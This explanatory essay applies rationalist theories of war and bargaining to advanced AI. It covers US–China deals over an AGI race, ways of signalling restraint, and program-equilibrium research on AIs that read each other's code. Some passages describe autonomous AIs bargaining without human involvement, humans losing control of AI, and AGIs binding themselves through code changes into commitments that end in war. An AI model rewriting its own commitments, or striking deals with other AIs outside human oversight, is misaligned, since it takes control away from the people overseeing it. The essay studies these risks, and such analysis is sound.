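# How advanced AI might let rival powers bind themselves, verify each other and merge

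## Why rivals fight when both would gain from a deal

Rival powers sometimes fight wars or run arms races that leave both worse off than a settlement would have. Researchers in AI safety and international relations have suggested that advanced AI could make settlements easier to reach, because it might let each side make promises that the other has good reason to believe. The rivals may be states, with the United States and China as the usual example, or AI systems with their own goals.

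In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write mainly about the dangers of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They also note that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which would create openings for coercion as well as cooperation. Why this ability would matter depends on why rivals fail to reach a deal without it. Political scientists developed an explanation for ordinary wars between states, and the AI proposals are based on the same explanation.

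### What a war costs and what a deal could save

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why wars recur even though both sides know beforehand that fighting is costly. If they agreed in advance on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce, they could keep what it would have destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what stops them from agreeing.

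Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a territory with a total value of 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A should accept any peaceful share above 0.5. B should accept any division that gives A less than 0.7, because B then keeps more than 0.3. Both states therefore do better than they would by fighting if they agree on any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7.

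Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning, and cA and cB are the two sides' costs, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is the sum of the costs, here 0.2, and it need not shrink when one side is stronger. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1, and B would have to accept a very poor deal that was still better than fighting. A party's fallback (the bargaining literature calls it the disagreement point) is what it expects to get if there is no deal. In the original example the fallbacks are 0.5 and 0.3, and a party with a better fallback can hold out for a better deal.

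Those two numbers are utilities. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that they reflect the agent's preferences, including preferences between gambles, and need not measure money or pleasure. The agent tries to maximize expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, utility equals territory, so each side would be as content with half the land for certain as with a coin toss for all of it. Most governments would probably prefer the certain half. Fearon shows that if both sides are averse to risk, they would both prefer some settlements to war even when fighting costs nothing. A leader who liked the gamble could prefer war to any settlement the other side would accept, and Fearon mentions Hitler as a possible case.

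An arrangement is Pareto optimal when no change could benefit one party without harming another. Every peaceful division of the whole territory is Pareto optimal, even one that gives A everything, because any change would take land from somebody. War is not, because A and B together expect 0.8 from a war but have 1 to share without one. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, therefore refers to the "inefficiency puzzle" of war. Since so many divisions are Pareto optimal, the two sides still have to haggle over which one within the bargaining range to choose.

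An arms race wastes resources more slowly than a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memorandum still recommended building, and Jervis observes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

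A race to AGI carries a danger that railways did not. Rendall and colleagues argue that haste could lead humans to lose control of AI, whichever country came first. In Fearon's model, a danger to both sides makes racing worse for both, which widens the range of settlements they would prefer to racing. But the range widens only if leaders believe in the danger, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experienced it.

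### Private information, and reasons to misrepresent it

A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If the costs stay at 0.1 but A puts its own chances at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, then A wants more than 0.5 of the territory and B wants more than 0.6, which adds up to more than the whole. The estimates cannot both be right, and rational leaders would know that. In principle they could pool what they know, agree on one estimate and again find a range of deals both prefer to war. But Fearon argues that each has a reason not to be honest. A state that looks strong or determined gets a better deal, so weak and irresolute states make the same claims as strong and determined ones, and the claims carry no information.

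He finds this in the weeks before the First World War. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". When the Russian foreign minister warned three days later that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, the warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a motive to say it whether or not it was true. Concealment can do the same damage as bluffing. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew more about their own army. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had simply announced that their chances were better than Russia thought, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

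States can back their words with actions a bluffer would hesitate to take, such as mobilizing troops, but mobilization raises the risk of war. The side making an offer also faces what Powell calls a risk-return trade-off. A more generous offer is more likely to avert war but leaves that side with less, and its best offer usually carries some chance of rejection.

AI could make all this harder. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count planes or missiles. They also note that after a secret cyberattack, one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already compromised its systems.

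Powell thinks, however, that private information leaves much of war unexplained. After a few years of civil war, fighters on both sides usually understand each other's strength and tactics quite well, yet they keep fighting. In 1939 British leaders became surer of what Hitler wanted, and this made them more willing to fight him.

### Promises that nobody can keep

Some deals fail even though both sides know everything they need to know. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they left each other alone than fight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings sustain cooperation in many other settings, but they do not help the gunslingers,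 because one who trusts the wrong person will be dead and unable to retaliate.

Surprise attack creates the same problem between states. Suppose A's odds of winning, 0.6 in the earlier example, rise to 0.75 if A strikes first and fall to 0.45 if B does. A will now keep the peace only for a share above 0.65. B would win with probability 0.55 by striking first, so B will keep the peace only if A's share stays below 0.55. No share satisfies both conditions, so under any split at least one side would do better by attacking first, even though both would prefer a 60–40 split to a war in which they attacked at the same moment. In general, no deal is self-enforcing when the gap between A's odds as attacker and as defender (here 0.3) exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting (here 0.2).

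Fearon doubts that this extreme case has started many wars. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the value of striking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes every other obstacle to a deal worse. Some analysts fear that AI will create such an advantage by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon is sceptical and expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He gives more weight to the commitment problems that arise when one side is growing stronger, which may well be the most serious kind where AI is concerned.

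Fearon's remaining explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne, for example, and a dispute over the choice of prince set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the others because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

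Powell argues that indivisible stakes are not a separate explanation for war. Suppose a war over an indivisible prize gives A a 0.6 chance of winning and B a 0.4 chance, and fighting reduces each side's expected value by 0.1. Tossing a weighted coin would offer the same odds without those losses, so A would expect 0.6 instead of 0.5 and B 0.4 instead of 0.3. States do not toss the coin because the loser would still have an army and could fight rather than accept the result. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which spares both parties to a contract the expense of a trial, but only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling. This argument seems right, and it implies that if AI gave rivals a reliable way to commit, it would also help them settle disputes over indivisible stakes.

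### No enforcer above states

Arbitration works because a court can enforce it. No comparable authority enforces agreements between states, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Anarchy gives rise to the security dilemma, which Jervis defines this way: many of the ways a state makes itself more secure make other states less secure. A state can therefore frighten its neighbours even if it wants nothing that belongs to them. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy threatened every country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British believed it was directed at them.

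Jervis analyses the problem with two games. In the stag hunt, everyone eats well if all the hunters hold their places, but a hunter who suspects that the others will leave does better to chase a rabbit. Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. Jervis remarks that each player would willingly give up the power to defect if the other did too. Much of the writing on AI and commitment is about how rivals might do this. States find it hard at present, partly because leaders cannot bind their successors or even their own future decisions.

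Fearon objects that the security dilemma does not explain war on its own. It explains why two frightened states arm and distrust each other, but not why they fail to strike a bargain, which has to be because of private information or a commitment problem. A remedy for one does not necessarily fix the other. The gunslingers would have learned nothing new from perfect transparency, and even if promises could have been perfectly enforced, the Russians still would not have known how good the Japanese army was.

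Both obstacles appear in current AI competition. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage describes companies and countries that might all be willing to follow common safety standards but have a reason to cut corners because they fear the others will cheat. He proposes verification like that used for nuclear and chemical weapons. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a rival has, but they have much more trouble finding out what the rival is doing with it.

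In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Such a pledge is a credible commitment only if the adversaries have reason to believe that breaking it would be impossible or would not benefit the United States. An ordinary penalty, such as a damaged reputation, may look small compared with what a dominant state could gain by breaking its word.

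### Bargains between governments and bargains between AI systems

Discussions of AI and bargaining often run together two cases that call for different solutions.

In one scenario, human governments use AI as a tool for settling with each other, perhaps to monitor a treaty or carry out its terms. The goals belong to people, who disagree among themselves, lose elections and change their minds, and a rival cannot read those goals from a file. Each government must also be able to trust the AI, including any part of it that the other side built.

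In the other case, the parties are AI systems with their own goals, powerful and independent enough to bargain for themselves, possibly without any human involvement. An AI system is made of code and numerical parameters, which another system could in principle inspect, copy or alter. Its goals might even be an explicit utility function, though this isn't guaranteed. Two such systems might have options that two governments lack, such as proving how they will act or rewriting their own goals.

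The calculation of the bargaining range applies to both cases, since it requires only two parties, a conflict and losses from fighting. The remedies are harder to transfer. For example, a proof that two programs will cooperate after reading each other's code does not directly apply to two parliaments.

The presence of AI does not by itself make bargaining easier, as the case of humanity facing AI systems shows. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies Fearon's model to this case and concludes that deals would be unusually fragile. Humans measure AI capabilities badly and cannot reliably interpret how the systems reach their plans, and the two sides would have no record of past wars from which to judge the odds. Goldstein confines his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power, because the stronger side's losses from conflict approach zero as the gap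 in power grows. In the model, a party that can win for certain and without losses has no reason to offer its rival anything.

### Four ways to make a deal hold

The proposals fall into four types, and some schemes combine them. A party can bind itself by giving authority to software or AI agents that will keep its promise even if the party later wants to break it. Rivals can exchange hostages, each placing something it values where the other can destroy it if the deal is broken. They can appoint an enforcer, a third-party AI system outside any signatory's control that detects and punishes breaches. Or they can merge, either by replacing their separate objectives with one compromise objective or by transferring their resources and authority to a new AI system that they design together.

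## Shifting power and the period in which a deal is possible

These arrangements would take time to build, and the balance of power between the rivals might change before they were ready. A side that is growing stronger cannot easily commit to being generous later. Its rival knows this, and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

### Why a declining power attacks

Powell shows that a large, fast shift in power can cause a war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and will be. Suppose a declining side, D, and a rising side, R, are dividing something worth 1, of which 0.2 arrives in a first period and 0.8 in a second. If they fight in the first period, each has a 0.5 chance of winning everything. If they fight in the second, D's chance is only 0.1. Whoever wins, each side loses a tenth of the value still to come, which is 0.1 if they fight in the first period and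 0.08 if they fight in the second.

War now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to D. If D keeps the peace, R can hand over the whole 0.2 from the first period, but the rest doesn't exist yet. By the second period, war is worth only 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.08 = 0 to D. If R makes the offers then, it will offer nothing, and D will gain nothing by refusing. D can therefore get at most 0.2 from a deal, so it attacks. Yet if R could bind itself to give D 0.45 in total, R would keep 0.55, and both would do better than the 0.4 that each expects from war.

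In Powell's own version of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers, which helps D, but not enough. R would accept anything above its second-period fallback, 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.64, so D could keep 0.16 of the later value. Adding the 0.2 from the first period gives D 0.36, still short of 0.4. In general, Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when the rising side's fallback grows by more than the total war would waste. Here R's fallback grows by 0.24, from 0.4 to 0.64, while a war now would waste 0.2.

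A smaller shift in power would make peace possible. If D makes the later offers, it has no reason to attack early as long as its later chance of winning is at least 0.15. If R makes them, that chance must be at least 0.35. Peace also depends on how much R can give D in advance. If half of the total value arrived in the first period, R could give D 0.5 immediately, and D would have no reason to attack. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that loans or foreign aid could ease the problem by increasing what the rising side can hand over early. This is discouraging for AI, since most of the wealth that rivals would be dividing comes after the shift.

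The speed of the shift also matters. Fearon studied states bargaining over territory that is itself a source of military strength, and found that they can avoid war if each small concession changes the odds of winning one only slightly. Giving up a mountain pass that suddenly tips the balance is more dangerous. Goldstein expects AI to produce such jumps, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly when developers train a system with more data and computing power, and because AI systems may speed up their own improvement. These jumps could change the odds between two rival states as well as between humans and AI.

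### How well the theory fits actual wars

Powell questions how often this mechanism operates. The shift has to be very large, and a state that sees one coming can often offset it by moving money from civilian to military uses. The strongest statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies hard to reverse. Powell accepts that this evidence is of little use for understanding places with weak institutions, where power doesn't depend on anything as clear-cut as a legislative majority.

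Monteiro and Debs (2018) raise a different objection in *An Economic Theory of War*. In Powell's model a rising state should want peace, because it will be stronger later, yet Germany and Japan were rising when they entered the Second World War. Powell's historical account suggests a partial answer for Germany. Hitler told a conference in November 1937 that Germany's relative strength would peak in 1943–45, so he may have seen Germany as a rising power that would soon start to decline. But this doesn't explain why he went to war in 1939, before the peak.

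A race to AGI could fit the theory better than most historical cases do, if a lead in AI would produce a sudden military advantage. A government might then have little time to catch up by spending more on weapons.

### Making a deal before anyone knows who will win

If promises lose their value once one side is far ahead, the rivals might do better to agree while either could still win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) contains a simple model of such a deal between the United States and China. Each country controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other will have 1. (The 10 units are there for scale and don't enter the calculation.)

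Forethought, a research organisation, assumes that each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of the units it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner of the race gets 10,000 units, a utility of 4, and the loser gets one unit, a utility of 0. At even odds, the race therefore has an expected utility of 2, the same as having 100 units for certain, whereas an even split would give each country 5,000.

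Let p be the American chance of winning the race. The race is worth 4p to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. An even split gives each country 5,000 units, which are worth about 3.70, so the United States prefers it as long as p is below about 0.92, and China prefers it as long as p is above about 0.08. Outside those limits the two countries could still find a deal, but the stronger one would insist on more than half.

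The table shows the smallest guaranteed share each country would accept instead of the race. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both receive that minimum.

| American chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

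Forethought shows that the surplus should be expected to shrink as both countries learn more about who is likely to win the race. Today's estimate of the odds has to equal the average of the estimates that might replace it, because anyone who expected to revise upward would already have done so. Suppose the US has a 0.9 chance of winning, and next year's news will move that to either 0.99 or 0.81 with equal probability. The surplus would become either 879 or about 8,260, an average of roughly 4,570, compared with 6,016 now. The average is lower because the surplus changes little when the odds are near even and falls steeply towards the extremes, so a shift towards an extreme reduces it more than an equal shift towards even odds raises it.

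Waiting is itself a gamble, because the terms of a later deal would depend on news that arrives in the meantime. Two risk-averse countries would both rather agree now to the average of the terms they might get later. The country in the lead might still want to wait if it expected to get half of whatever surplus remained, because its position without a deal would tend to improve. Forethought answers that the weaker country can offer it a larger share to sign early.

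A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the Forethought paper posted on the forum LessWrong, replied that some agents might not need to agree in advance. The winner could share the winnings afterwards, much as an insurer might pay people whose houses had burned down and only then collect a little from everyone else. This requires a winner who sees a reason to act as though a deal had been made. The commenter acknowledged that not all agents may be able to do this when it first matters, and governments seem especially unlikely to.

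### How much depends on the assumptions

The case for an even split depends heavily on risk aversion. If each country valued every unit equally, racing at even odds would be worth 5,000.5 units on average, slightly more than the 5,000 from splitting. A government that mainly wants its country to survive is probably closer to Forethought's assumption than one that wants to spread its ideology as far as possible. However, the model leaves out the resources lost to racing and fighting, which would give even risk-neutral countries a reason to settle.

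The stakes matter just as much, and nobody knows what they are. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the even gamble would be worth 1,000 units, and an even split would suit both countries only if the American chance of winning was between 0.15 and 0.85. There may also be no winner. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage, because the country that had it would also need to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. A government that expects a stalemate has less reason to insure itself against defeat.

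Disagreement about the odds is less of an obstacle here than in the simple territorial dispute, where a small amount of optimism on both sides was enough to prevent a settlement. Each country could believe that it had a 90 percent chance of winning, and both would still accept an even split. If each believed that it had a 95 percent chance, however, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, so they could not agree on a split. Such overconfidence is quite possible because, as Goldstein points out, there is no obvious way to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a conflict.

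Secret progress is harder to deal with. If an American breakthrough raised the country's chance to 0.97, the United States would no longer accept an even split. China would know this, so it might take an American offer of an even split as a sign that the United States had made no such breakthrough and was perhaps behind. China could then hold out for more, and even a sincere offer might fail.

The model also assumes that both countries keep the deal. Suppose one of them pulls ahead and can either keep its 5,000 units or try to take all 10,000. Success would raise its utility by 0.30, while failure could leave it with 1 unit and lower its utility by 3.70. It should therefore break the deal only if it is more than about 92 percent sure of success. Enforcement wouldn't have to be perfect, as long as it left the stronger side less sure than that. But a decisive strategic advantage would remove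 the doubt, so the means of enforcement would have to be in place before either side had one.

### Agreements that expire

Governments may be reluctant to sign away half of all future resources in one treaty. Forethought suggests that they could begin with resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and commit to negotiating over the rest towards the end of that period. A limited deal is less risky for leaders who don't know how their country's values will change, or who don't fully trust the AI systems advising them.

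Forethought's example is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. The signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and Forethought thinks the review clause may have made the treaty possible. Antarctica was probably an easy case, though, because nothing a country was likely to do there in 30 years would have let it dominate the others.

An expiry date on an AI deal could recreate the problem Powell describes. Suppose that after 20 years one country would have a 95 percent chance of winning a race for the next 10,000 units. It could then demand at least 6,310 of them, and its rival would have lost the protection that made an early deal attractive. Both countries can foresee this, so each has a reason to spend the 20 years racing for a better bargaining position. Forethought acknowledges that this might cause the original deal to unravel.

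This objection seems strong against a deal that only divides resources, but it is weaker if the deal also controls how fast each side gains power. Forethought describes an arrangement in which both countries grow in proportion and answer small violations with small retaliation. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities for a similar reason. In Powell's model, such limits would help by keeping the shift in power in any one period too small to justify a war.

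Maintaining a balance indefinitely could be expensive. Powell describes a separate commitment problem, in which a state goes to war because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might push the United States into war or some form of dictatorship, and wondered whether the country had a duty to start the war at the best available moment. A treaty that lets both sides keep arming at the same rate would leave them with that expense.

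### Restraint by the country that expects to win

A country that expects to win outright may have little interest in sharing, but it still has a reason to reassure its rivals, because they might attack before it wins. Patell and Guest examine a "strategy of restraint," an American pledge meant to provide this reassurance. The United States would keep its lead and give up only the option of using it to threaten other countries' survival.

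They analyse the difficulty with a simple game. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The United States can send a costly signal, after which the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose the United States tries to signal restraint by spending money that it won't get back whether or not it keeps its word. A restrained government would pay to avoid a war. An aggressive government would also pay, and has even more to gain, because avoiding war gives it the chance to dominate. The rival therefore can't tell from the payment which kind of government it faces. A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its word is more useful, but it is hard to set high enough, because a sum that seems enormous today could be trivial in an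 economy transformed by AI. Intentions can change too, as new leaders take office or as current ones discover how much power they have.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many measures, none of which would be enough alone. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for national sovereignty into the specifications developers use to define how their AI systems behave, and strengthen congressional oversight of first strikes and covert action. Some of these measures could backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons programmes might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

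Patell and Guest also consider more drastic steps. The United States could build weapons that cannot fire first, keep AI chips in a foreign country able to seize them, or set key assets such as military data centres to shut down automatically if it launched a first strike. They think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today.

The strategy is hardest to carry out when a rival is certain that the United States will win. A less certain rival might doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. Suppose the rival thinks each of these three steps has a probability of 0.6, given the ones before it. The chance of destruction is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. If a preventive war would be a quarter as bad for the rival as destruction, it should attack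 only when that chance is above 0.25, so it waits.

If the rival becomes certain about the first two, the chance rises to 0.6. The United States would then have to bring it below 0.25 solely by changing the rival's view of how the United States would behave once nobody could stop it. Patell and Guest note that this is easier if the rival expects the American advantage to be temporary, because the reassurance has to last only until the rival catches up.

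## Credible commitments between agents that can read each other's code

The rival in Patell and Guest's game must choose whether to wait or attack without knowing which kind of government it faces. Two AI systems might avoid this problem, because one program can in principle read another before deciding how to treat it. Game theorists have studied such programs since the 1980s and have shown that selfish players who meet only once can cooperate, even with no court to enforce a deal, if each can read what the other has committed to.

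### Cooperation between identical programs

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 each | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | 0 each |

Without a way to commit, both defect and get 0, when they could have had 2.

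In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code as input, then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program will defect, and A will get 0 at best. By symmetry, neither player has a reason to switch. Fearon's gunslingers could not do this because each would learn of a betrayal only after the shot, whereas here it would show up in the code before anyone moved. The scheme assumes that the code a player reveals is the code that will act, and that nobody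 can replace it afterwards.

Cooperating only with an identical program is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player added an irrelevant comment to the code, the two programs would defect against each other. Rival laboratories working separately would not produce identical programs, so they would have to agree on the whole text beforehand. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to draw up the list in advance.

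### Cooperation between different programs

A program could instead run its opponent's code and see what it does. But if both programs begin by simulating each other, the simulations nest without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating without running a simulation with a small probability, say 5 percent. The rest of the time, it simulates its opponent and copies what the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, after about 20 levels on average, and every level above it also cooperates. However, an opponent that always defects will exploit the program 5 percent of the time. With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

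Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit FairBot. But the outcome between two FairBots is hard to predict, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will.

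They do cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs. Suppose such a system can prove, of some statement, that if the statement is provable then it is true. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, F1 and F2, the argument runs as follows:

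1. F2's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof that F1 cooperates. F1's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof that F2 does. The system can prove both facts by inspecting the code.
2. Suppose there were a proof that both cooperate. It would yield a proof that F1 cooperates, so F2 would cooperate, and a proof that F2 cooperates, so F1 would too.
3. The system can therefore prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
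4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove outright that both cooperate.
5. Given enough time to search, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Step 4 works, despite looking circular, because the system can construct a sentence, L, which amounts to "if L is provable, then both cooperate". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove what L states, and it can also prove that L is provable. Together these give a proof that both cooperate, so by step 3 both cooperate. We have now shown that if L is provable, both cooperate. This is what L states, so the reasoning is itself a proof of L. L is therefore provable, and both cooperate.

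None of this requires the programs to match. Two FairBots can use different programming languages and even, within limits, different formal systems.

But the outcome depends heavily on what the programs search for. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, because the same argument now produces a proof of mutual defection. Against a FairBot whose search has a length limit, the program cooperates and FairBot defects.

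FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits the unconditional cooperator. A country whose AI visibly promised restraint whatever anyone else did could be exploited in the same way.

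These programs are still a long way from practical use. Duclaux and colleagues used computer-checked proofs to establish how the programs behave, in about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents. They did not run the proof searches that the programs would have to perform, which are finite but far too long to run.

### Readable commitments can also sustain bad deals

In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a more general result about commitment devices, which can be programs, contracts or constitutions, as long as each can respond to the other. Their result is a folk theorem, meaning that it describes all the outcomes self-interested players could sustain. With suitable devices, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other set out to punish it. Each player's device carries out its part of the agreed outcome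 if the other device is the expected one, and otherwise punishes the other player.

This includes some very unequal outcomes. In the game above, a player can always guarantee itself at least 0 by defecting. Suppose A's device tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate or defect if B's device always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. If B accepts this, A averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5. B's best response is to accept, because it would get 0 by refusing. A could defect up to two-thirds of the time before B would do just as well by refusing.

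Mutual defection also remains stable, because a player facing a program that always defects cannot gain by changing its own program. Duclaux and colleagues worked out every equilibrium among a set of eight programs and found that they fall into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, they both cooperate with probability 11/18 and average 1.5. In the third, they always defect and get 0. Readable code can remove the fear of cheating, but the players still have to settle on one of many enforceable deals.

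Agents also need to be able to read quite a lot of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program learned about its opponent, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). In one test, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 percent sure of facing a suitable partner. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Programs that insisted on certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. If both players can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other but acts differently, they face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma again.

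### Revealing secrets only to a committed counterpart

The players so far have known everything relevant about each other except what they would do. Fearon's other obstacle, private information, needs a different device. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this obstacle with two countries on the verge of war. Country 2's army may be weak or strong, and Country 1 doesn't know which. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, which a strong Country 2 rejects.

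Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which is in one of two places. Suppose Country 1 would gain 0.1 from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 0.2 from an attack on the wrong one. While it has to guess, it would lose 0.05 on average by attacking, so it holds off. If it knew the location, it would attack. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, even though this means war.

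DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that reveals its owner's secrets only to a counterpart whose device commits it to the agreed deal. Country 2 could then admit inspectors knowing that Country 1 had ruled out a sneak attack. If Country 1 submitted any other device, it would learn nothing and face punishment. They prove a folk theorem for this case too. The players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it would expect if the others punished it while keeping their secrets. Some of these outcomes waste nothing, including ones that players could not reach through unverified statements alone.

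The theorem assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure, so a country may hide a weak army but cannot pass it off as a strong one. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack these abilities, and they present the result as an upper bound on what very transparent agents could achieve.

### The race to commit first

Being able to make binding commitments also gives each side a reason to commit before the other does. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger. Agents that choose purely by expected consequences will give in to a credible threat, and will make threats when they expect others to give in. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

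In the territorial dispute from the start, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. If A binds itself to fight unless it gets 0.69, B's best response is to accept 0.31. If B moves first and insists on 0.49, A will accept 0.51. But if each binds itself before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 1.18 and they fight.

More time to think would lead to better commitments, but an agent that waits risks having to accept someone else's. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These two mathematical definitions of a reasonable split can give different answers. Years later the AGIs meet and end up in all-out war.

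One objection is that people rarely carry out such threats today. Kokotajlo replies that an AGI could adopt a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and that concern for reputation might restrain it less than it restrains people. Another objection is that any system foolish enough to fall into this trap would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. He also isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

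The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies cooperation failures between powerful AIs, also warns in its 2026 research agenda that credible commitments could let several parties lock in incompatible demands. *Boomerang* proposes a compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that decision conditional on the others' decisions. This could prevent some accidental clashes, but only among agents that adopt the protocol and have no faster way to bind themselves.

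Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer propose a "safe Pareto improvement", which makes a clash between demands less destructive without changing the demands. Suppose A and B send AI agents to bargain over the territory. Both governments tell their agents to choose demands as they otherwise would have, but to settle any clash by a lottery that gives A a 0.6 chance of the whole territory. Nothing changes if the demands are compatible, and if they clash, the lottery spares both sides the losses of war. The change is "safe" because both governments do at least as well in either case, so neither has to estimate how likely a clash is.

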